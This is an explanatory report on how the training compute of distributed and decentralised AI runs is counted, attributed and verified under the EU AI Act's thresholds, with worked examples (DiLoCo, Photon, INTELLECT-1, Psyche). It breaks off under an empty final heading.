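# Verifying reported compute use in distributed training, with and without a central coordinating party

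## How a training run is spread over many sites, and why its compute is reported

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. (FLOP here means a total, while FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, and they rely on developers to report it. Reporting was fairly simple when a large run took place in one building that one company controlled. Some runs now extend over several data centres, and others use computers that strangers contribute over the internet. This makes it harder to determine how much compute a run used, who must report it, and how an outsider could check the report.

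Large training runs are spread over many sites partly because of how much electricity they need. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain at a single location. It notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were already trained using more than one data centre. Many writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, but the paper reserves "distributed" for training that a central entity coordinates across physically distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on computers that many parties contribute without a central coordinator. A coordinator is the person or organisation that assigns the work, combines the results or decides who may take part.

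### What a training step costs

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the computer runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token. The computer then compares the predictions with the real text. The backward pass calculates the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and the list of these directions is the gradient. Finally, an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, adjusts each parameter slightly. This adjustment is called the update. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

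Nearly all the arithmetic happens in the forward and backward passes, and it grows with the number of parameters and tokens. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a model of one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, which took 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training on 250 billion tokens took ten times as many.

Regulators care about this total because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adds some practical advantages: compute is quantifiable, developers can measure it early in a model's life, and outside parties can verify it. Spreading a run over many sites puts outside verification in doubt.

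Even a perfect count of compute is open to objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, that better algorithms make a fixed threshold outdated, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. It advises never using compute alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* reaches a similar conclusion, treating compute as a first filter that triggers notification and closer evaluation. An error of a few per cent does little harm to such a filter unless the run is near the threshold.

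### Four workers and one model

No single chip could finish a large run in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. The most important method for distant sites is data parallelism. In a run with four workers, A to D, each worker is a machine or a whole cluster. Each holds a full copy of the same model and gets a different quarter of the training data. In every step, each worker runs the forward and backward passes on its own data and computes an update. The workers then exchange and average their updates.

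Suppose one parameter is 0.50. A's text would move it to 0.46, B's to 0.48, C's to 0.42 and D's to 0.44. The average is 0.45, and all four copies adopt it. The same happens to every other parameter, so the copies are identical again before the next step. The run's compute is the total used by all four workers, and no worker can calculate that total from its own machine alone.

The exchange involves a lot of data, because every worker has to send and receive a number for every parameter at every step. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes four seconds to process. If the exchange takes one more second, as it might inside a data centre, the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. Over the public internet, the example assumes the exchange takes 60 seconds, so the chips do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues give figures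 for a real training run on 25 billion tokens, which would take 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Under ordinary data parallelism, it would move 441 terabytes between sites and take 109 hours over a link of one gigabit per second. These delays explain the use of single large data centres with specialised networking, which outsiders can also find fairly easily.

### Exchanging less often

The solution is to let each worker take many steps alone before exchanging anything. Workers A to D start from the same copy of the model, each take 500 steps on their own data, and then average their models. In the internet illustration above, they exchange about once every 33 minutes, and the useful share of the time rises from 6.25% to over 97%. It is not obvious that the average of four models that have drifted apart is itself a good model.

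Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that sites can average their models only occasionally and still converge at the same rate as if they averaged at every step. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest form of the training step, on convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also the lowest point overall. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 steps. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

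*DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), an influential method from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), uses two optimisers. Each worker takes H steps with a standard inner optimiser, then subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones. An outer optimiser treats the average of these differences over all workers as a gradient and uses it to update the shared copy. In the example, the average difference is 0.05, so plain averaging would change the shared value to 0.45. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and this worked much better than plain averaging in the paper's tests.

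With eight workers, a model of 150 million parameters and H = 500, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same data and compute. The paper's figure of 500 times less communication is the value of H. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source reproduction, nearly matched data parallelism at the same factor of 500, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 13.68. A larger H can also worsen the results. In the original tests, exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity 2.9% worse than exchanging every 50. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes such losses to copies that diverge too far before they are combined.

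DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one is as large as before, and workers sit idle until it finishes. In Streaming DiLoCo, the subject of the 2025 paper, workers send one slice of the model at a time, keep training while it is in transit, and round each number they send to four bits. With one exchange per slice every 100 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of 400 and peak traffic by a factor of eight, at equal quality. In simulation, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. Data parallelism needed links of 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The method seems easy to break, though. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reproduced only the training during transit, without the slicing, a model of 1.5 billion parameters diverged within about 900 steps.

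In these earlier methods, all the workers still had to synchronise together, so one slow or broken site held up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that constraint. A central program, the syncer, merges slices from whichever workers have sent them, without waiting for the others. In the team's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and the new method needed 0.84, a reduction by a factor of about 240. Without four-bit rounding, the new method needed 3.3 gigabits per second, a reduction by a factor of 60.

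The team also did a real training run of a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight workers in four regions of the United States. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and a speed more than 20 times that of conventional methods. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a conventional run at that scale would have arranged more bandwidth beforehand. The run is good evidence that ordinary links between data centres suffice, though its support for the factor of 20 is weak. *AutoLoCo* (2026) refines the method by adapting the interval between exchanges during the run. It needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo needed 100, with slightly better loss.

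The factor of 500 refers to the number of exchanges, the factor of 400 to the bits sent over a whole run, and the factor of 240 to link speeds in a simulation, so they are not directly comparable. All three concern traffic, and none is a saving in FLOP. In the 2023 comparison, DiLoCo and the data-parallel method it was compared with used exactly the same compute. A run that crosses a legal threshold inside one building still crosses it when its developer spreads it over eight. But the developer no longer needs the single site and the very fast network that used to reveal such a run.

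### Who sees what

An auditor needs to know where the records of a run are, and that depends on how the workers exchange their updates.

In a master-worker system, one machine hands out work and collects results. A recent example is Decoupled DiLoCo, where this central machine is called the syncer. At every step, each worker sends the syncer its step count and the number of tokens it has processed since the last merge. The system also logs which workers took part in each merge, which ones failed and when they came back, in enough detail for the team to replay the run bit for bit. Whoever operates the syncer therefore has nearly everything needed to calculate the run's compute, namely the size of the model and the number of tokens each worker processed. Each worker has its own data and its own copy of the model. In this design it also stores the latest step number it has received for every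 other worker, so one site's records would show that the run extended beyond that site. The syncer needs only ordinary processors and no AI chips, so the machine with the best records may be one of the least conspicuous. Its token counts come from the workers, which is harmless within a single company, but if the workers belong to someone else, the coordinator's records depend on what their owners report.

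Federated learning was developed for a different purpose, to train on data that was held on many people's devices and could not be moved to one place because of privacy or bandwidth. An aggregation server sends the current model to the participants, each takes several steps on its own data, and the server computes a weighted average of their updates. The server's operator knows who returned an update in each round and how many steps it asked for, so it can state with confidence how much compute it requested. It can only infer how much the participants performed, because it does not see their data and an update alone does not prove that a participant ran every step. Participants see the model and their own data, and need not learn anything about one another. In many federated systems only a sample of participants takes part in each round, so the list of contributors changes during the run.

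Peer-to-peer exchange uses no central server. In a ring, for instance, each worker passes partial sums to its neighbour until everyone has the average. A participant sees its own work, the messages from its peers and the resulting model, but no one receives a record of how much work each participant did unless the software keeps one. A single organisation can still control a run that has no central server, as Google DeepMind did when it ran every machine in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where updates pass through a single server, from operational centralisation, where an organisation tells each chip what to do and monitors it. A fully peer-to-peer network would have neither. Newcomers would join without anyone's approval, and other participants would check their work using cryptographic proofs.

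As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had reached that point. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI finds that the field is growing about 20-fold a year and that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but considers it unlikely that decentralised developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. If that is right, the largest runs will still have a coordinator for some years, and runs without one will mainly involve smaller models.

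### Counting, attributing and checking

"Verification" of a compute report can refer to three different tasks, and success at one of them does little for the others.

Counting a run's compute means adding up its FLOP under a stated rule, and honest people can get different totals if they use different rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips that repeat some of their calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and both numbers would be correct if the first left out the repeated calculations and the second included them.

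Attributing compute means linking the total to a person or organisation that is accountable for it. This is easy when one company trains across eight data centres. In a network that anyone may join, there may be no one who is required to report the total, even if it is known exactly.

Checking a compute report means testing it against evidence that the claimant does not control. A report can claim work that never took place, which is a risk for a network that pays contributors for computation. It can also omit work that did take place, which is a risk for a regulator that applies a compute threshold. Detecting omissions requires different evidence, because a complete log of the declared steps can show that those steps happened but not that no other chips were running elsewhere.

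Current law mostly relies on compute figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Erben et al., 2026) compared the regimes of three jurisdictions, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on self-reporting. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate, that developers had disclosed every relevant run, or that nobody had stayed under a threshold by splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

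## Counting the compute of a run that spans several sites

A compute figure is only useful to a regulator who knows what the developer counted. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives detailed instructions for estimating that total. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

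The European Commission published these guidelines on 18 July 2025 and may amend them as technology changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from a law firm, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. This might point to a revision, but the evidence is thin. The law firm describes no change to the counting rules, and its second date differs from the original only in the year. The Commission's download page gives the 18 July 2025 date and lists no other version.

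The Commission uses two definitions of training compute, one for each of its main thresholds. A model that can generate language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. For this lower threshold, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it means cumulative compute, which should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a company uses one model to write training text for another, generating the text changes no parameters, but the compute used can still count towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

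### Counting from the chips

Developers may use any method they like, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The annex describes two methods. The hardware-based one multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s). U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Chips in a real run fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

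If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and adds up the results. The annex has no separate rule for sites, but the developer can add up the compute from each site in the same way.

Suppose a run spans two sites, with 4,000 H100s at site A and 1,000 at site B. Both sites train for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation.

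- Site A: 4,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Site B: 1,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Both sites: about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each site performs fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the run as a whole exceeds that threshold by about 2.5%. Someone who inspected only site A, which has four fifths of the chips, would conclude that the run stayed under the threshold.

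Workers that join midway are easy to count in principle. If site B joined on day 31, it would contribute half as much, and the total would fall to 9.2 × 10²⁴. In a network where computers join and leave every hour, the developer can add up chip-hours instead of listing hundreds of periods. The Commission does this in two of its examples, one of which starts from 200,000 hours on the Nvidia A100, an older chip.

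For a run that uses several types of chip, the Commission tells developers to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This can give the wrong total if the types also differ in utilisation. For example, a run might use 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation and 1,000 A100s at 50%. With the Commission's peak of 300 TFLOP/s for the A100, the average peak is 644.5 TFLOP/s and the average utilisation is 40%, and the formula gives a total about 15% too high. Calculating each type separately and then adding the results avoids the error. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot discount lower-precision operations. But many chips have a higher peak speed at lower precision, so the peak speed H has to match the precision that the run used.

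### What a margin of 30% does near the threshold

The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a developer has to estimate compute before training ends. It expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. For the two-site run, a margin of 30% either way gives a range from 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the threshold. The range around any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP also includes it.

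The annex has no rule for this situation. The most natural reading is that the developer should compare its best estimate with the threshold, which puts the two-site run above it. But if the engineers estimated utilisation at 39% instead of 40%, the total would be just under 10²⁵. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry body, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and even an error of that size could move this run across the threshold.

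Suppose the developer leaves out site B altogether and reports 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true total is 25% higher, which is within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that knew about site B could hardly call this figure its best judgement, but an auditor who checked only whether it was accurate enough would accept it. The auditor therefore also needs a list of the sites the figure covers.

### Counting from the model

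The architecture-based method needs no information about chips. The developer multiplies the number of full passes, each consisting of a forward and a backward pass, by the number of operations in one full pass. For a large language model of the usual transformer design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this comes to approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training.

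The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about four. The computer uses one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the error depends on the parameter, and another of each to calculate how the error depends on the incoming number, which it passes back to the previous layer. The optimiser's arithmetic adds little to the total, because it happens once per batch and a batch contains many tokens.

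For one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. D, the number of training tokens, includes repeated passes over the same data. Another model in the annex was trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer who used the dataset's size instead would report a figure 164 times too low.

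The compute calculation for a run over several sites uses the sum of the tokens processed at each site but counts the model's parameters only once. If the two-site run trained a model of 100 billion parameters, its total compute corresponds to about 17.1 trillion tokens, of which site A processed 13.7 trillion and site B 3.4 trillion. Both sites hold copies of the same 100 billion parameters, so counting both copies would wrongly double the total compute.

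The formula 6 · P · D leaves out some of the arithmetic. For the one-billion-parameter model in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, it gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 25 billion tokens, while the researchers reported 1.9 × 10²⁰. The gap is within the 30% margin. It may be partly explained by rounding of the parameter count and by the omitted work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission says this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost every language model meets that condition, since one twelfth of a million-token input is only about 83,000. In the usual derivation, however, the condition applies to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), not to its parameter count. For a model with a width of 8,000 and inputs of 96,000 tokens,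 the omitted work would be about as large as 6 · P · D itself. A developer that trains on very long texts should therefore count the operations directly.

A second exception is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Putting all of its parameters into the formula would overstate the compute.

### Comparing the two counts

The hardware method uses records of chips and hours, and the architecture method uses records of the model and its data. If both sets of records are accurate, the totals should roughly agree. A 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, includes this agreement among the possible ways to verify a declared figure. An auditor can put the comparison into a single number by solving for the utilisation:

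U = 6 · P · D / (N · L · H)

This implied utilisation is the share of their peak speed the chips must have reached to process the declared tokens in the declared time.

The Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German article on the European rules. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion tokens, which the data records should show if the estimate is right. H100s at full peak speed would need 10.7 million chip-hours for the same arithmetic. If the developer's logs showed 30 million chip-hours, the implied utilisation would be 36%, which is believable. Logs showing 12 million would imply 89%, which no auditor should accept without an explanation, because it suggests that some chips are missing from the report or that the developer has overstated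 the tokens. Logs showing 60 million would imply 18%. The chips might then have waited on slow links or repeated work after failures, but they might also have trained something else.

One of the Commission's own examples, Model H, looks odd under this comparison. It has one billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. For the architecture method to give the same total, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest count the annex gives for any model. With that largest count, 36 trillion, the implied utilisation would be 16%. Either the chips were used much less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or some of the hours went to something other than ordinary training passes. Where the developer can measure utilisation, doing so is safer than assuming a value.

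The warning matters more when sites are far apart. In the earlier illustration of training over the internet, chips that exchanged updates at every step did useful work only 6.25% of the time. If they ran at 40% of their peak while working, their utilisation over the whole run would be 2.5%, and a developer who put 40% into the formula would report 16 times the actual compute. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise and often preferable, and suggests the hardware method for a first estimate. This order of preference seems right for runs over slow links.

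A report can be incomplete even when the methods agree. If the developer leaves out site B's chips and tokens, both totals fall by a fifth and the implied utilisation is still 40%.

### Which work counts

The annex settles a number of cases for the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Computation | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Training the models whose weights (parameters) the developer averages, merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
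| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation) | No |
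| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations in order to save memory | No |

The rule on averaged weights covers DiLoCo and similar methods. The compute of every worker counts, however rarely the workers communicate.

Excluding repeated calculations resolves the earlier example of an operator with two truthful totals. The lower total is correct under the European rule, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends the same treatment. A developer that takes U from its chips' counters should therefore leave out the repeated calculations. If the counters show 53% of peak speed and a quarter of that activity is repeated calculation, the right value for U is about 40%.

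Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because selecting the 10 required generating the rest. If an attempt to generate data fails and the developer discards the results, that compute does not count. The Commission also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. Suppose site B spends its 60 days generating training text for site A, with as much arithmetic as before. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the text remains private and 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it is publicly accessible, though the model learns the same from it either way.

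Such work can make up a large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts synthetic data at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4 model, and calls this a relatively extreme case. A stronger model, GPT-4o, produced the data. A developer in this position has to estimate the operations of a model it does not own and whose size it may not know. Epoch AI also objects to leaving out parent models and reward models, since both can add a great deal to the final model's capabilities. In an early demonstration of distillation, a small model kept 97% of its parent's capabilities and took only 3% of the parent's compute to train. The exclusions make the count easier but weaken the link between the count and the model's capabilities.

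### Work that the annex leaves open

Distant workers sometimes deliver an update after the others have moved on, and the coordinator discards it. The annex has no rule for this. A discarded update changes no parameters, so it falls outside the narrower definition for the 10²³ threshold. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it is closer to a failed experiment, which does not count, than to the 90 rejected samples of synthetic data, which do. The developer needed those samples to find the best 10, but a late update doesn't help select anything. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to exclude discarded versions and branches of a model also supports excluding late updates.

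The hardware formula still includes late updates because the chips were running, so two permitted methods can produce different totals for the same run. If one in eight of site B's updates arrived too late, leaving them out would bring the two-site total just under 10²⁵. The safest report would give the total including discarded work and state the discarded part separately. If the coordinator accepts a late update but gives it less weight in the average, its full compute should count because the work contributed to the model.

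Work repeated as a check raises a similar problem. Site B has a quarter as many chips as site A, so in 60 days it could repeat a quarter of site A's training steps to confirm that the results match. The two sites would perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but only 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would go into training the model. The nearest rule in the annex excludes purely diagnostic work, and an exact repetition fits that description well. The architecture method excludes the repetition automatically if the developer counts each token only once. The developer should still be able to show that the repeated results never entered the model, because otherwise it could report ordinary training as checking.

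Some decentralised networks have validators, participants who check or score others' work. A validator might run the model on test data with and without a worker's update, to see whether it reduces the error. If the score only decides whether the worker gets paid, the computation looks diagnostic and need not count. If the score also decides which updates enter the model, the case for counting the computation is much stronger, because the selection improves the model in the same way as choosing the best synthetic samples. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a full pass, so if validators run one forward pass on a tenth as many tokens as the workers train on, they add about 3% to the total, which is more than the gap between the two-site run and the threshold.

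A site can also contribute without computing any updates. In distillation, site B might run the parent model and send its predictions to site A, which trains a smaller model to imitate them. The annex excludes the compute for training the parent but does not mention the compute for producing the predictions. The predictions serve the same purpose as private synthetic data, so the general rule about contributions to capabilities favours counting that compute. The same reasoning applies when many sites generate attempted answers to problems and one site trains on the best of them, as in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI found that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. A count limited to the site that updates the parameters would miss a growing share of the compute in such runs.

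### When several jobs are one run

The threshold applies to a model, so a developer has to decide which jobs went into that model before adding up their compute. Counting too few jobs would make it easy to stay below the threshold by splitting the work, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, but counting too many would combine unrelated projects.

Common ownership is a poor test of whether sites belong to the same run, because one company can train unrelated models at two sites and two companies can train one model together. Ownership does help outsiders collect evidence, though. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the regulatory role of companies that rent out computing power, proposes that these providers estimate each customer's compute use from the chips' activity, hours of use and peak speed. The estimate is an upper limit for any single run the customer carried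 out with that provider. But the customer may have used the chips for one large run, for several small ones or for operating a finished model, so the provider also has to find out which.

An exchange of updates is much better evidence, because two sites that regularly combine their updates are training the same model, and their compute belongs together. However, jobs can also belong together without such an exchange. Site A could train alone for 60 days and then send its checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, to site B, which continues the training. The final model would still have taken 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two sites could also train separately and average their models once, at the end. The Commission's rule on merged weights has to cover this case, and does, because there is no natural cutoff between averaging every 500 steps and averaging once.

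Grouping training runs by shared weights covers all these cases, but it can include too much. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then develops two specialised versions from it, one for programming and one for medicine, with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. All three models share weights, and together they took 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But neither specialised model contains the other's training, so each totals 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the company later merges the two, the merged model contains the base training and both specialisations, so its total is 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

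The workable method is therefore to trace the final weights back to every training job whose results entered them, and to count each job once. The developer then adds the other work that the Commission includes, such as generating private synthetic data. This approach is compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's advice, which is to treat separately trained models as one model, with all of their compute, if the developer combines them and then trains the result further. A chat model and a safety filter that only run side by side remain two models.

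A model's training can span more than one company, for instance when one firm publishes its weights and another continues the training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a firm that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If site B belonged to an independent firm that had downloaded site A's finished model, its share would be a quarter, below that threshold. This rule concerns who has legal duties, and the total compute that went into the weights would still be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

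A coordinator that logs every merge can easily trace the ancestry of the model. In a peer-to-peer run, each participant may end up with a slightly different copy, and each copy may contain work from almost everyone. The criterion still gives a definite total for every copy, but a participant may know nothing about the others' chips or hours, and can't use the hardware method without that information. The architecture method requires only the model's size, which every participant knows, and the number of tokens, which the participants or their software would have to record and add up.

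## What makes someone the coordinator of a run

A regulator who wants to know the total compute of a run can ask its coordinator, if it has one. The European guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its model, so it matters who the coordinator is. But the people behind several recent runs claim that nobody is in charge, and in one network the title of coordinator belongs to a computer program.

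### One server or one organisation

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training by whether the run is centrally controlled, not by the distance between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Kryś and colleagues would call that run distributed if one company operated all the sites.

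The paper also sorts runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. xAI trained Grok 3 in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, and many contributors in many places trained a model called INTELLECT-1. A fourth type, with several parties using computers in one location, is hypothetical so far. The paper uses INTELLECT-1 as its example of decentralised training, which fits badly with its own definition, because a startup called Prime Intellect organised that run and only approved contributors could join. The number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone was in charge.

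The paper's distinction between algorithmic centralisation (one server) and operational centralisation (one organisation) works better. INTELLECT-1 was centralised only operationally, because its workers averaged their updates among themselves. Operational centralisation matters more for a compute report, because an organisation that assigns all the work can add it up even if no update passes through its own machines.

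### Seven functions

Operational control covers several jobs, and different people can hold them. Seven of these jobs, or functions, bear on a compute report:

- Writing the code. The programmers determine whether the software records how many tokens each worker processed.
- Choosing the data. Whoever does this knows how many tokens the run should use, and often which worker gets which part.
- Admitting workers. This requires a list of participants, or at least of their accounts.
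- Combining the updates. A record of this step shows whose work entered the model.
- Paying the workers. The payments show how much work each participant claimed.
- Stopping the run. Whoever can do this can also comply with an order to stop.
- Releasing the model. The publisher is usually the easiest party for outsiders to find.

Someone who admits workers, assigns data to them and combines their updates is a coordinator in the sense used so far. Writing the code for a run is much weaker evidence, because anyone can use free software without its developers knowing. Paying for the run falls between the two, since a sponsor may leave all the decisions to others.

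### Runs with an obvious coordinator

When a company trains a model in its own data centres, it holds all seven functions. OpenAI did not publish the size or training compute of GPT-4.5, but it clearly could supply both figures. The only complication is that a company may rent some sites, in which case the landlord can cut off the machines there but can't see how their work fits into the rest of the run.

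Federated learning also has a clear coordinator, though it divides the functions among more parties. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for training language models this way. One of the participating institutions, or a trusted third party they choose, can host the central program, called the aggregator. The institutions keep their own data, so the host decides who takes part but not what they train on.

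The team's largest model had seven billion parameters. The aggregator was in England, and the four participants, with eight H100s each, were in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra. The 32 chips computed for 95.5 hours at a reported utilisation of 7.1%, which gives about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the hardware formula. This estimate is rough because the reported utilisation is unusually low. At a more typical 40%, the total would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team itself divided a public dataset among the participants, so the experiment tested the software more than it tested cooperation between independent institutions.

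Photon shows that a run can have a coordinator even when no central server combines the updates. The software can combine updates at the aggregator or let participants exchange them directly, for instance in a ring. Direct exchange removes the algorithmic centralisation but leaves the host in charge of everything else. The host has a limited view of the participants, because the aggregator treats each one the same way whether it is a single chip, a cluster or a small federation of its own. Photon also supports secure aggregation, which lets a server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual one. A host that uses it can still coordinate the run but has less evidence about each participant's work.

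INTELLECT-1 was larger, with ten billion parameters and one trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6 · P · D. At its peak, 14 participants supplied 112 H100s. They trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes averaging their copies of the model. Prime Intellect had a fixed model, a known dataset and a list of approved participants, so it could report the total almost as well as a company using its own data centres.

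### A program with the title of coordinator

Nous Research, another startup, built a network called Psyche, which uses a smart contract as its coordinator. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the contract stores the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies random numbers that determine which data each worker gets and which workers witness the others' activity. It also waits for enough workers to connect before training starts, and removes a worker if enough others report that it has stopped responding.

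Workers send compressed updates directly to one another, and each worker applies them to its own copy of the model. The contract does no training and combines no updates. At the end of each stage, some workers upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and send the contract the checkpoint's address.

The contract assigns work and keeps the list of workers, as a coordinator typically would, while people handled the remaining coordination. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* provided for central screening of everyone who supplied computers to the trial network, with open entry to follow later. Nous Research also chose the design and data for the first run, a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. The results appeared on the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face account.

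The plan was to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost half of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. But a published checkpoint that other researchers later tested had been trained on only 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced that it was moving on to several new models. It listed the datasets it would mix for them and named a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance as the starting point for another. The same announcement states that smart contracts coordinate these runs with "no human intermediary".

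That claim is believable for routine tasks, such as handing out the next batch of data, but wrong about the larger decisions. Nous Research decided what to train, on which data, and when to move on to something else. The company trained a later model, Hermes 4.3, twice. According to Nous Research, one version used 24 Psyche nodes and the other used the traditional centralised method. A regulator could ask the same company how much compute either version used.

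### Open entry and central selection

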